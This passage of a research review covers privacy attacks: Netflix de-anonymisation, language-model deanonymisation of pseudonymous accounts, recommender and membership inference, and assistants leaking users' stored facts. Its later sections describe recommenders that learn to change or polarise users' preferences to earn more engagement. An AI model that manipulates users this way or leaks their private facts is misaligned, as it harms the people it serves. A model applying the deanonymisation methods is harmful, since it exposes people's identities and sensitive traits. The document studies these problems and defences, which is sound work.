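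The record with the highest score may belong to someone else, since seven in eight customers weren't in the table. The attacker therefore accepts the best record only if its score beats the runner-up's by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. When the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the method again, it usually reported, correctly, that there was no match.

The method singled out 99% of records using eight ratings and their dates, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of records. Without dates, the method still identified 84% from eight films, six of them correct, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated. These tests drew the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix data itself, so they measure how distinctive the records are, not how often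 a real attacker could learn the necessary facts.

In a more realistic trial, the researchers tested a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their real names. They found two matches, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up. For nearly all the other users, the gap was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, and Narayanan and Shmatikov call the trial a proof of concept that gives no estimate of how many IMDb users an attacker could identify. One of the matched records contained strong opinions on *Fahrenheit 9/11* and ratings of two films about Jesus, from which they guessed the person's politics and religion. The match is strong evidence of what this person watched, but the guesses about belief are ordinary attribute inference and can be wrong.

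Netflix awarded the prize in 2009 and planned a second contest. *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, warned that the new data would include ages, gender and ZIP codes. AP's *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010) reported that Netflix cancelled the second contest that March, after a lawsuit accused it of breaking a federal law that bars video rental firms from publicly sharing customers' film preferences. Netflix settled the suit, and staff at the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, closed their own investigation because of assurances from the company. In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), Narayanan and Shmatikov called the day of the cancellation a sad one and said they had expected any second release to have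 safeguards, such as including only customers who had opted in.

Cancelling the second release did not protect the people whose data was in the first. Once someone has linked a viewing history to a name, the person it belongs to can't safely discuss those films under a new pseudonym, because mentioning a few of them would be enough to match the pseudonym to the same record.

### Linking accounts through free text

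The Netflix method needs a table of ratings, but most of what people write under a pseudonym is ordinary text. Matching it to a person used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) automated the work with language models in four stages. First, a model reads a person's posts and summarises the clues, such as jobs, places and interests. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers and retrieves the candidates with the closest lists. Next, other models compare these candidates and pick one or none. Finally, the system uses a confidence score to decide whether to name the match or abstain, as the Netflix method did with the gap between the top two scores.

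The results are given as precision, the share of named matches that are correct, and recall, the share of people with a true match whom the attack correctly finds. An attacker can raise precision by answering only when confident, but this lowers recall.

The researchers needed accounts whose owners were known so that they could check their results. They took users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and had a model remove names, links and other direct identifiers. They also split individual Reddit users' posts in two, either by forum or by date with a year's gap, and tried to match the halves.

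| Accounts to match | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix-style method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Posts in Reddit's main film forum to posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Earlier to later Reddit posts by the same person | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

The film forums allow the fairest comparison with the older method, because both methods used the same films, estimated ratings and dates. Recall was much higher for people who wrote more. At 90% precision, it was 3% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places, who made up nearly half of the total, and 48% for those with ten or more films in common.

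In a separate test, an AI agent searched the open web for the people behind 338 Hacker News profiles stripped of identifying details. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The agent also tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published. The researchers judged that it got nine right and two wrong, and it refused or abstained on the rest. Nobody could confirm those answers, and the interviews were the only case in which someone had really tried to conceal people's identities.

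The recall figures are probably higher than they would be for careful people. Users who advertise their LinkedIn page may also reveal more in their posts, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles their secret one. Some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts may also have been in the models' training data, but the models did better when set to reason for longer, so memorization alone can't explain the results.

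Lermen and colleagues argue that precision should carry over better than recall, because a cautious attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about other people. This is less certain when few of the accounts have a match. They estimate that the attack would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. By a rough calculation, the attack could then wrongly name someone for only about one in a million unmatched accounts. The test included 5,000 unmatched accounts, far too few to measure such a rate. Even if the attack made no errors on them, its true error rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the matches it named would be correct. An attacker who already suspects that an account belongs to one of a thousand employees is in a much stronger position than one who searches the whole internet.

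### What recommendation lists give away

A shop that publishes no customer records may still publish lists of the form "customers who bought this also bought". *You Might Also Like*, a 2011 paper by Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, showed that changes in these lists can reveal individual purchases, even though each list pools thousands of them. Princeton CITP's plain-language account of the work, also titled *You Might Also Like*, gives the example of a Mozart fan who plays a Justin Bieber song, which makes the recommender treat Mozart and Bieber as slightly more similar.

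A single change in a book's recommendation list reveals little, because any of the site's many users could have caused it. But an attacker may know from public reviews that someone owns a dozen books. If a new title rises on the lists of eight of them in the same week, the most likely explanation may be that this person has just bought it. Obscure books are the most useful to the attacker because a single purchase can change their lists, whereas the list for a popular book like *To Kill a Mockingbird* follows general trends.

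The attack is more accurate when it makes fewer inferences. On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, it made 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy and six at 90%. Calandrino and colleagues also built a recommender much like Amazon's and ran it on the Netflix ratings, for which they knew every true answer. At 90% accuracy, the attack recovered 4.5% of the transactions of sufficiently active users. Recovering even a small share matters because a single purchase can reveal an illness.

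These inferences differ from guesses about taste. Hunch, a recommendation site, asked its users personal questions and published statistics on how the answers correlated. In a test with eight simulated users, a predictor that used those statistics to guess each secret answer from the known ones was right 34% of the time. The attack was right 74% of the time, because it detected the effect of the answers themselves. It also works best on people with unusual tastes, who are the hardest to predict.

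An attacker can also make a recommender reveal what someone bought. Some recommenders find the customers most similar to a given person and suggest what those customers bought. The attacker creates several fake accounts and gives each the same few purchases that the target is known to have made (about eight in a system with hundreds of thousands of users). The accounts most similar to each fake one are then the other fakes and the target, so any new item the system recommends is probably one the target bought. The same risk applies to any feature that responds visibly to private behaviour, including an assistant whose choices depend on what it knows about its user.

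### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was used to train a model. Membership can be sensitive in itself, for instance if everyone in the training set was a patient at an HIV clinic.

The attack computes a score $M(x)$ for a record $x$, chosen so that training records tend to score higher, and classifies $x$ as a member if $M(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. A simple score is how well the model predicts the record, since models often fit their training data better than new data. Raising $\tau$ mislabels fewer non-members as members but misses more true members. The AUC, with members and non-members as its two groups, summarises the results over all thresholds, and 0.5 again means guessing.

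An attack with an unimpressive AUC can still badly compromise a few people's privacy. Suppose an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members flags 50 of the members and only one non-member. It misses 95% of the members, but almost everyone it flags really was in the data. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends also reporting how many members an attack catches when it is allowed to flag only 1% or 0.1% of non-members.

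An attacker may try to find out whether a recommender's training data included a person's history, one particular purchase or click, or a tie between two friends. According to He and colleagues, single interactions are more revealing than a person's presence in the data, because most people would mind others learning what they bought more than learning that they used the shop.

Some attacks need only the list of recommended items to infer whether a person is a "member", someone whose data trained the recommender. In the earliest, the attacker trains an imitation of the recommender on similar data whose members are known, and learns how recommendations for members differ from those for other people. In a later version, the attacker instead opens an empty account to see what the system recommends to a stranger, then checks whether the target's recommendations look more like that list or the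 target's own past choices. Lists of ten items or fewer often provide too weak a signal for such attacks. The attacks also assume that people outside the training data receive generic bestsellers, but many current recommenders personalise for newcomers from their first few clicks.

People's histories can leak even when the data stays on their own devices. In federated learning, each device trains on its owner's history and sends a central server only the changes to the shared numbers that represent each item. In one study in the survey, the server identified with over 90% accuracy which items people had interacted with. The method required some of the training settings, including how many untouched items each device mixed in as negative examples.

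He and colleagues also question what many of these attacks measure. A recommender may give a horror film a high score for someone because the training data records them watching it, or because they like horror and similar viewers watched it. An attack that can't tell these apart may be predicting taste rather than detecting membership. A proper test would train the recommender with and without that one interaction, hold everything else fixed and compare the outputs. Until such tests are common, an attack's high accuracy shows that the attacker can guess what someone watched, but not that the trained model leaked it.

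### The comparisons behind language models

The human comparisons used to train language models can be private too. In the landlord example from the first section, the prompt says that someone's heating is broken, and the choice between the letter and the lecture records what a labeller preferred. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could tell if such comparisons had been used to train a model. Their attack, PREMIA, can target either a prompt with one of its answers or the whole comparison, which includes the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

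For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, PREMIA calculates how much training has changed the answer's probability, by comparing the trained model $\pi_\theta$ with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that did not learn from the comparisons:

$$\rho_y=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A high ratio suggests that $y$ was a chosen answer in the training data, and a low ratio suggests that it was rejected. The score for a whole comparison is the ratio for the chosen answer minus the ratio for the rejected one. If training doubled the probability of the letter and halved that of the lecture, the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If a comparison had no effect on the model, both ratios would be near 1 and the score would be near 0.

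The DPO loss pushes these same ratios apart, which is the main reason to expect DPO to leak. In RLHF, usually done with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the comparisons train only the reward model, so the language model never learns directly from the labeller's pair. Feng and colleagues also argue mathematically that DPO fits its training comparisons more closely. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because it compares upper limits on each method's error and omits the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

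The experiments used two public datasets. One contains questions and answers from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more votes as preferred. The other contains film reviews based on IMDb and treats the more positive text as preferred. The table gives AUCs, with the models roughly in order of size.

| Model | Stack Exchange, chosen answer, DPO | Stack Exchange, whole comparison, DPO | Same, PPO | IMDb, whole comparison, DPO | Same, PPO |
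|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange, models trained with DPO leaked heavily at every size, while attacks on those trained with PPO did little better than guessing. Whole comparisons were easier to detect than single answers, but older attacks cannot exploit this because they were designed for single texts. On Mistral 7B, the older attacks detected chosen answers with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.60, compared with 0.80 for PREMIA.

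Model size mattered mainly on the easy task, which was to prefer positive reviews. That is a simple rule, and Mistral 7B could tell chosen from rejected texts with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of one pass through the data. A model that has learned the rule treats new reviews just like the ones it trained on, so an attacker has little to detect. The smaller GPT-2 models seem to have relied more on the particular examples they trained on. No such simple rule predicts which answer Stack Exchange users will vote for.

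The gap between the methods may be partly due to their settings. The DPO runs used a learning rate about nine times that of the PPO runs, and larger steps can make a model fit individual examples more closely. PPO's privacy did not come with lower quality. On Stack Exchange, the reward model scored Mistral 7B's answers slightly higher on average after PPO than after DPO. But Feng and colleagues attacked only the language models. A reward model trains directly on the comparisons, so a company that released one might expose information about them that its chatbot does not.

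Feng and colleagues call PREMIA an optimistic attack and treat its results as a practical upper bound on the danger. The attacker needs the full text of the suspected comparison, the probabilities that the trained model gives to both answers, and a suitable reference model. These conditions are realistic for a model with published weights, but much less so for a commercial chatbot that returns only text. The reference model does not have to be an exact match. With OpenLLaMA 3B as the reference for the 7B model, the AUC for whole Stack Exchange comparisons was still about 0.88. The upper bound is not mathematically proven, so a better attack with the same access could exceed it. They also report only AUCs, which do not show how many comparisons an attacker could identify with very few false alarms.

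The results do not carry over to pretraining data, the text that language models learn from first. Feng and colleagues cite extensive tests by Duan and co-authors in which most membership attacks on this data barely beat random guessing. The data are vast and models train on them roughly once, so each document leaves little trace. Sets of comparisons are far smaller, and developers often train on them several times; the DPO models in these experiments were trained on theirs three times. Differential privacy is the best-known remedy, but Feng and colleagues did not test it.

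## What a personalised assistant reveals to others

An assistant that answers emails or books travel for someone sends messages to people who cannot see its user model. But those people do see the assistant's choices, which depend on the model, so hiding the model does not keep it private.

Suppose a client asks a user's assistant to suggest a restaurant for a meeting and doesn't mention diet. The assistant suggests only vegetarian places. A week later the client asks it to arrange catering for a workshop, again without mentioning diet, and it orders vegetarian food. The client now has good reason to think the user is vegetarian, although nobody told them.

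As with the tofu buyers, each clue multiplies the odds. Suppose 5% of users are vegetarian, and an assistant always picks vegetarian food for them but does so only one time in ten for everyone else. The restaurant choice then raises the probability that a user is vegetarian from 5% to 34%, and the catering order raises it to 84%. These figures depend on how often the assistant picks vegetarian food for everyone else. If it orders vegetarian food for every group as a safe default, its choices don't reveal whether its user is vegetarian.

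A leak is direct when the message states the personal fact, and inferential when the message only contains clues that let the recipient work it out. Language models inferred personal facts from Reddit comments in the same way, but here the assistant wrote the text. The terms are not settled, and Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, call the second kind "behavioral" leakage and use "inferential" for what the system itself works out about the user.

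### Facts that assistants state outright

In *CIMemories*, an earlier test of direct leakage, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with about 147 facts each. They gave a model all the facts about one person and asked it to write to someone such as a landlord or a loan officer. GPT-5 labelled which facts each task needed and which were inappropriate to share, answering in turn as three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. Only unanimous labels counted. Another model then listed the facts in each message, counting only those stated in full.

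The violation rate was the share of facts that a model revealed at least once when it should have withheld them, across five attempts at every task. It ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. In one case, a model mentioned a higher dose of blood pressure medication in a message to a financial aid office. But GPT-4o's messages also included only 44% of the facts that the tasks needed, compared with 58% for Qwen. Stricter privacy instructions to GPT-5 likewise reduced both inappropriate and necessary sharing. GPT-5's violation rate rose with use, from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it attempted each of the 40 five times.

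These models are now old, but direct leaks still occur in products. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, told Google's Gemini about two invented people in a series of chats and later had it send emails. In 31.9% of the tests, the email contained the stored fact the researchers were testing for, though the current chat had not mentioned it. Of 83 kinds of fact, 59 leaked at least once, including a home address and an immigration status. The researchers call this a proof of concept and assumed prompts that were adversarial or triggered the leak by accident, so the rate does not measure how often everyday emails leak stored facts.

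An assistant can also state a fact that nobody told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user mentions the date of an appointment in one chat and a booking code in another. In a third, the user comes across a public directory in which that code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three chats show that the user is going to counselling there on that date. The researchers wrote 288 such cases and then gave the assistant an ordinary task that did not require the sensitive fact. The assistant ran on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and was instructed not to volunteer private facts. It still stated the whole fact in at least two of three replies in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used. Checking each piece of information for sensitive content before saving it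 would not have prevented the leaks, because each piece was harmless when the user supplied it.

### Facts that a recipient can work out

A judge that looks only for stated facts misses messages that reveal a fact indirectly. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure these indirect disclosures. It combines ten invented personas, ten sensitive attributes (six health conditions, two religions, low income and financial distress) and ten routine tasks, such as booking a hotel or arranging a dinner. Leaving out implausible pairs, such as pregnancy for a man, gives 950 cases.

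Each persona's memory contained 27 ordinary statements on topics such as hobbies, receipts and meetings. For each case, the researchers mixed in three records, such as a note from a clinic, that pointed to one sensitive attribute. The assistant read the memory and an incoming message, then wrote a reply. Another model, playing the recipient, read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes.

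A recipient can also guess correctly by luck, or from something else in the memory. The researchers therefore ran a control without the three sensitive records and subtracted its result. With $N$ cases and five replies to each, the inferential leakage rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{cases}}\Big(\max_{i\le 5} I(y_i)-\max_{i\le 5} I(y_i^{\varnothing})\Big)$$

Here $I(y)$ is 1 if any guess based on reply $y$ names the attribute and 0 otherwise. The reply $y_i$ is written with the sensitive records, and $y_i^{\varnothing}$ is written without them. The direct leakage rate is the share of cases in which at least one of the five replies contains the attribute's name or a synonym, such as "diabetic" or "T1D". Both rates exclude the few combinations in which the task required the assistant to act on something in the sensitive records.

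The researchers tested each model with an ordinary prompt and with one that also told it not to overshare and to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

| Model | Direct, ordinary prompt | Inferential, ordinary prompt | Direct, privacy prompt | Inferential, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
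| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the privacy prompt, the first three models disclosed the attribute directly in fewer than 1% of cases, yet the recipient could infer it in 16.2% to 25.2%. The recipient's first guess was correct in 13.0% to 21.0% of cases. The prompt made the replies only slightly less useful, since every model still met all of a task's requirements in at least 90% of them.

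Many of the clues came from help that the task didn't require. In replies for users with high blood pressure, the assistant asked for low-sodium food or no added salt. In another case, a coordinator invited a woman with type 1 diabetes to a conference and asked if the hotel should know about any special needs. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol asked for a "refrigerator suitable for storing insulin", and the recipient's first guess was diabetes. In the control, none of the guesses was diabetes.

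The assistant could have met this need discreetly by asking whether the room had a refrigerator, since guests ask that for many reasons. For the low-sodium meal, it could have asked for the menu and let the user choose. Huang and colleagues also suggest that when a helpful request might reveal something sensitive, the assistant should explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending it.

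The insulin case also shows a weakness in the measure. It counts as inferential because "insulin" is not on the list of names for diabetes. A request for a halal or certified kosher meal counts as inferential too, though most people would say that such messages all but state the fact. The published rates do not separate these messages from subtler clues such as a low-salt dish, so part of the gap between direct and inferential leakage comes from a narrow definition of direct leakage. The rates also count a case if any of five replies leaks, whereas a real assistant usually sends one. For GPT-6.1 Sol with the privacy prompt, the rate for a single reply could be anything from roughly 5%, if each leaking case leaks in only one of the five replies, to 25%, if it leaks in all five.

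Further tests on GPT-6.1 Sol suggest that two obvious remedies, deleting the names of sensitive conditions from memory and letting the model reason for longer, would not work well. With the privacy prompt, the recipient's first guess was right in 21.0% of cases when most of the records named the attribute, and in 20.6% when none did. Records could reveal a condition without naming it, as a list of diabetic supplies did. With the ordinary prompt, longer reasoning cut direct leakage from 18.1% to 4.9%, but first-guess inferential leakage fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

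### Recovering a hidden user model with ordinary requests

A recipient who can send further requests can learn more. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker the assistant is supposed to deal with, such as a collaborator or a supplier. The attacker sees only the assistant's replies and visible actions, not the user's account or the stored memories. Every message must be an ordinary request, so the attacker cannot ask what the assistant remembers.

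The UMPeek attack tests rival explanations for what the assistant does. It starts with a choice the request left open, because a choice the client asked for is not evidence about the user. For example, if the assistant suggests a vegetarian restaurant when the client didn't mention diet, UMPeek records "the user may be vegetarian" as a hypothesis and repeats the request to see whether the assistant makes the same choice again.

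Repetition can't rule out that something about the request led to the choice. Perhaps the restaurants near the meeting are mostly vegetarian. UMPeek therefore switches to a different task, such as catering, for which the rival explanations predict different choices. A vegetarian order supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy order contradicts it, unless the client asked for meat. UMPeek accepts a claim only if the choices support it and none contradicts it. It would not conclude that the user's diet is religious or medical, because these choices could not show that.

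Li and colleagues scored the attack, UMPeek, by F1, which is 1 if it recovers every stored fact and adds no false ones, and 0 if it recovers nothing. With up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek averaged 0.619 across four benchmarks and three memory systems. The best of seven older attacks scored 0.100, but this comparison overstates UMPeek's advantage, because several of the older attacks try to extract stored text, which is impossible in this setting. In a fairer comparison, UMPeek scored 0.281 when it made about the same number of follow-ups in a fixed order, and 0.651 when it chose each request based on earlier answers. The first reply alone revealed almost nothing.

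The researchers also attacked three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and the company Mem0, making at most three requests per target. UMPeek averaged 0.500 and the best older attack 0.180, though their margins of error overlapped on Google's service. There were only 20 targets per service. The researchers had first confirmed that the service had stored each fact, so the scores measure how easily an outsider can recover a stored fact, not how much the services expose overall. The published examples are mild, such as an interest in travel photography.

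### What the defences cost

Li and colleagues tested three defences. PrivacyChecker checks whether the information in a reply suits the setting. The Theory-of-Mind defence assesses how the person asking could use the reply. The counterfactual defence compares the assistant's choice with the one it would have made without the user model, adds up the differences over successive requests, and withholds a choice once the total passes a threshold.

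Each cell of the table shows UMPeek's F1 score (lower is better), followed by the assistant's score on the personalised tasks (higher is better). The task scores use a different scale for each benchmark, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Benchmark | PrivacyChecker | Theory-of-Mind | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 (choosing a suitable reply) | 0.324 / 0.664 | 0.445 / 0.682 | 0.260 / 0.482 |
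| PersonaLens (everyday tasks) | 0.503 / 0.273 | 0.631 / 0.236 | 0.172 / 0.155 |
| ETAPP (using software tools) | 0.421 / 0.118 | 0.454 / 0.390 | 0.280 / 0.356 |
| LoCoMo (questions about long chats) | 0.034 / 0.095 | 0.247 / 0.404 | 0.037 / 0.288 |

After 16 follow-ups, UMPeek still recovered about 90% as much information from an assistant with the Theory-of-Mind defence as from an undefended one, and about 65% as much from one with PrivacyChecker. Both defences check each reply separately, so they can approve a reply about the restaurant and a later one about the catering without accounting for what the two reveal together.

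The counterfactual defence cut the attack's average F1 score to 0.187, the lowest of the three defences, because it targets the difference that the attacker looks for. But that difference is also the benefit of personalisation to the user. On PersonaMem-v2, the assistant scored 0.482 with this defence and at least 0.664 with either of the others. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds, but none stopped the attack while keeping the assistant as useful as it was without a defence.

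This trade-off is less severe when the outsider doesn't have to see the choice. A request for a refrigerator serves the diabetic guest almost as well as a request for insulin storage, and reveals far less. A caterer, however, has to know what food to bring.

### Invented people and real users

Nearly all these results come from tests on invented people. One advantage is that researchers can delete three records from an invented person's memory and run the test again. The same recipient model reads the replies from both runs, so if it guesses too readily, it does so in both. InferPriv is therefore good evidence that the sensitive records cause the leaks.

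InferPriv is much weaker evidence of how often real users' secrets leak, which depends partly on what real memories contain. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users who donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request. About 7% of the memories contained information in the special categories of EU privacy law, such as health or religion, compared with 10% (three records in 30) in InferPriv. At least one such memory had been saved for 54% of participants, and 35% had one about health. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. The results suggest that InferPriv's memories are fairly realistic for many users, but the study did not look at messages sent to other people.

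The model that played the recipient is less realistic. Huang and colleagues prompted it to infer private attributes, which a hotel clerk has little reason to do. A colleague, however, may already know enough about the user to be sure of something the model could only guess. The measured rates could therefore be too high for strangers and too low for acquaintances. The study did not test human recipients.

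A model's reliability as a judge depends on the question. Checking whether a text contains a known fact is easy, and in the Gemini audit GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels on 99% of 500 responses. But a judge that assesses only meaning can miss statistical traces, such as small shifts in length or style. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained a classifier to detect these traces in replies from Claude Opus 4.6, using the CIMemories personas. With both at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the classifier detected 14.0% of the private facts and an ordinary model judge detected 8.2%. An attacker would first need many replies from the same model to train the classifier, so the hotel clerk could not use this method.

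The hardest question for a model judge is whether a message should have included a fact. Under contextual integrity, that depends on the norms of the setting, and in practice it also depends on what the user wants. In the conference case, three models agreed that the reply did not need to mention insulin, so asking for a refrigerator to store it counted as a leak. But the coordinator had asked about special needs, and some people who travel with insulin would want the hotel to know. Others would be upset that a work contact had learned of their diabetes. Because the personas are invented, only a study of real users could show how many of these leaks are unwelcome.

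## Why a system may gain by changing what people want

A feed can change people's tastes as well as reveal them, as when someone sees so many cycling videos that they take up cycling. A system rewarded for engagement can sometimes earn more reward by changing a person's tastes than by catering to them.

### A feed with two kinds of video

Suppose a feed shows one video at a time to someone who likes football. Each football clip (type A) brings 1 unit of engagement. Each of the first three clips of angry political commentary (type B) brings 0.5. By then the viewer has acquired a taste for it, and every later type B clip brings 1.5.

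Ten football videos produce 10 units of engagement. Ten commentary videos produce 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 1.5 = 12, so a system that maximises total engagement shows commentary. Judged by the viewer's original tastes, those ten commentary videos are worth only 5.

Over $n$ videos (three or more), football earns $n$ and commentary earns $1.5n - 3$, so shifting the viewer's taste earns more only beyond six videos. A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 for commentary with 1 for football, picks football, and faces the same comparison next time, so it never starts the shift. It would still benefit from a shift that somebody else had caused. If an election campaign had already given the viewer a taste for commentary, commentary would earn 1.5 to football's 1 from the first video.

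Many systems have no fixed end point and instead discount the future, counting a reward $k$ steps away at $\gamma^k$ of its value. In an endless feed, football then has a total value of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and commentary $(0.5+\gamma^3)/(1-\gamma)$, so shifting what the user wants gives the larger total once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.79. The two simulations of far-sighted recommenders described below used $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

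Some real tastes can earn a system more than others, for ordinary reasons. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) mentions that a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. The system doesn't need any notion of persuasion for this to matter, because training favours the sequences of videos that earned the most.

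A log of clicks can't establish that someone's preferences have changed. If a person starts watching more commentary, the feed may have changed their taste, or it may previously have shown them too little of something they always liked. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that in the second case, the feed changes lastingly because of what the system has learned about the person.

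### Incentives that a change of training can uncover

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether short-sighted training always keeps a system from starting on the commentary. They consider a recommender whose score depends on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise that score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. The audience becomes more predictable if people's tastes change, or if the people who are hard to predict leave.

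In their terms, an incentive is present when some behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden from a learner that would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, however long it trained. In the football example, the incentive to shift is present over ten videos but hidden from a system that learns from one video at a time. A developer may unknowingly rely on the incentive staying hidden, then adopt a new training method that uncovers it.

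To detect this, the researchers built very small test problems. In one, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. A program that counts only the current round should always defect, which is the desired result here. Cooperation would mean the program had learned to give up reward now for a better position later, as the commentary feed does with its first three clips.

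Programs with ordinary training almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method in which many copies learn side by side. It periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each one still trained only on the current round. The selection step spans many rounds, so it favours programs whose earlier moves led to higher scores later.

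Some programs cooperated even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the cause is a correlation between cooperating and receiving higher rewards. A program that tends to repeat its actions mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, so even a program that ignores the future can learn to associate cooperation with higher rewards. Consistent with this, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs without selection. This happened only with a particular starting point, without which the program always learned to defect.

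The same paper includes a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. When a reader sees an article at the top of the page, that reader's type becomes more interested in similar articles. Readers are also more likely to return if they like what they see. The recommender was trained only to predict the next click. In 20 paired runs, population-based training made it accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests moved further overall. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those with population-based training changed the audience more than equally accurate ones without it. This difference did not appear among the less accurate recommenders.

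The simulation is evidence that a developer can change how far a recommender exploits such drift without changing its training goal. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the results don't show that real news feeds change their readers.

They also tried a countermeasure called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from changing one audience goes to the next learner. This largely worked in the small tests but not on the news site. The copies of the site became increasingly different, so a recommender that had adapted to one audience kept being moved to others with different tastes.

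### Polarise first, satisfy later

The incentive is clear in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) traces two ways a recommendation can affect reward. It can earn reward directly when the person clicks on it, and it can change the person's opinions, which then affect what they click on later. The paper calls user tampering "learnable" if a system can increase its expected reward by changing opinions.

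Whether a trained system actually exploits user tampering is a separate question. They define this by comparing the system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations cannot affect anyone's opinions. If the second system would make a different recommendation in at least one situation, the first exploits user tampering. The commentary feed meets this definition, because if tastes were fixed, commentary would keep earning 0.5 and training would settle on football. A feed that changed people only as a by-product of showing them what they already liked would not meet it.

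The researchers simulated a recommender that chose 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point for every click. One of the five simulated users, who was strongly left-wing, began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Research on social media has found that seeing a lot of opposing content can make people more partisan, so the researchers added a crude version of that effect. Each article from the opposing side raised a partisan user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

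The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out left-wing and centrist articles and observed which ones the user clicked. If the user leaned left, it spent the second quarter mainly on right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. It then showed mostly left-wing articles for the second half. For right-wing users it did the reverse. Nothing could polarise the centrist, who got articles that matched their existing tastes. The recommender followed the same phases with partisan users who were not in its training.

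By a rough calculation, this strategy gains more clicks than it loses. Each right-wing article shown to the strongly left-wing user loses about 0.3 clicks, the difference between 40% and 10%. If seven of them pushed the user to the ceiling, the system would lose 2.1 clicks and then gain 15 × 0.35, or about 5, over the last 15 articles.

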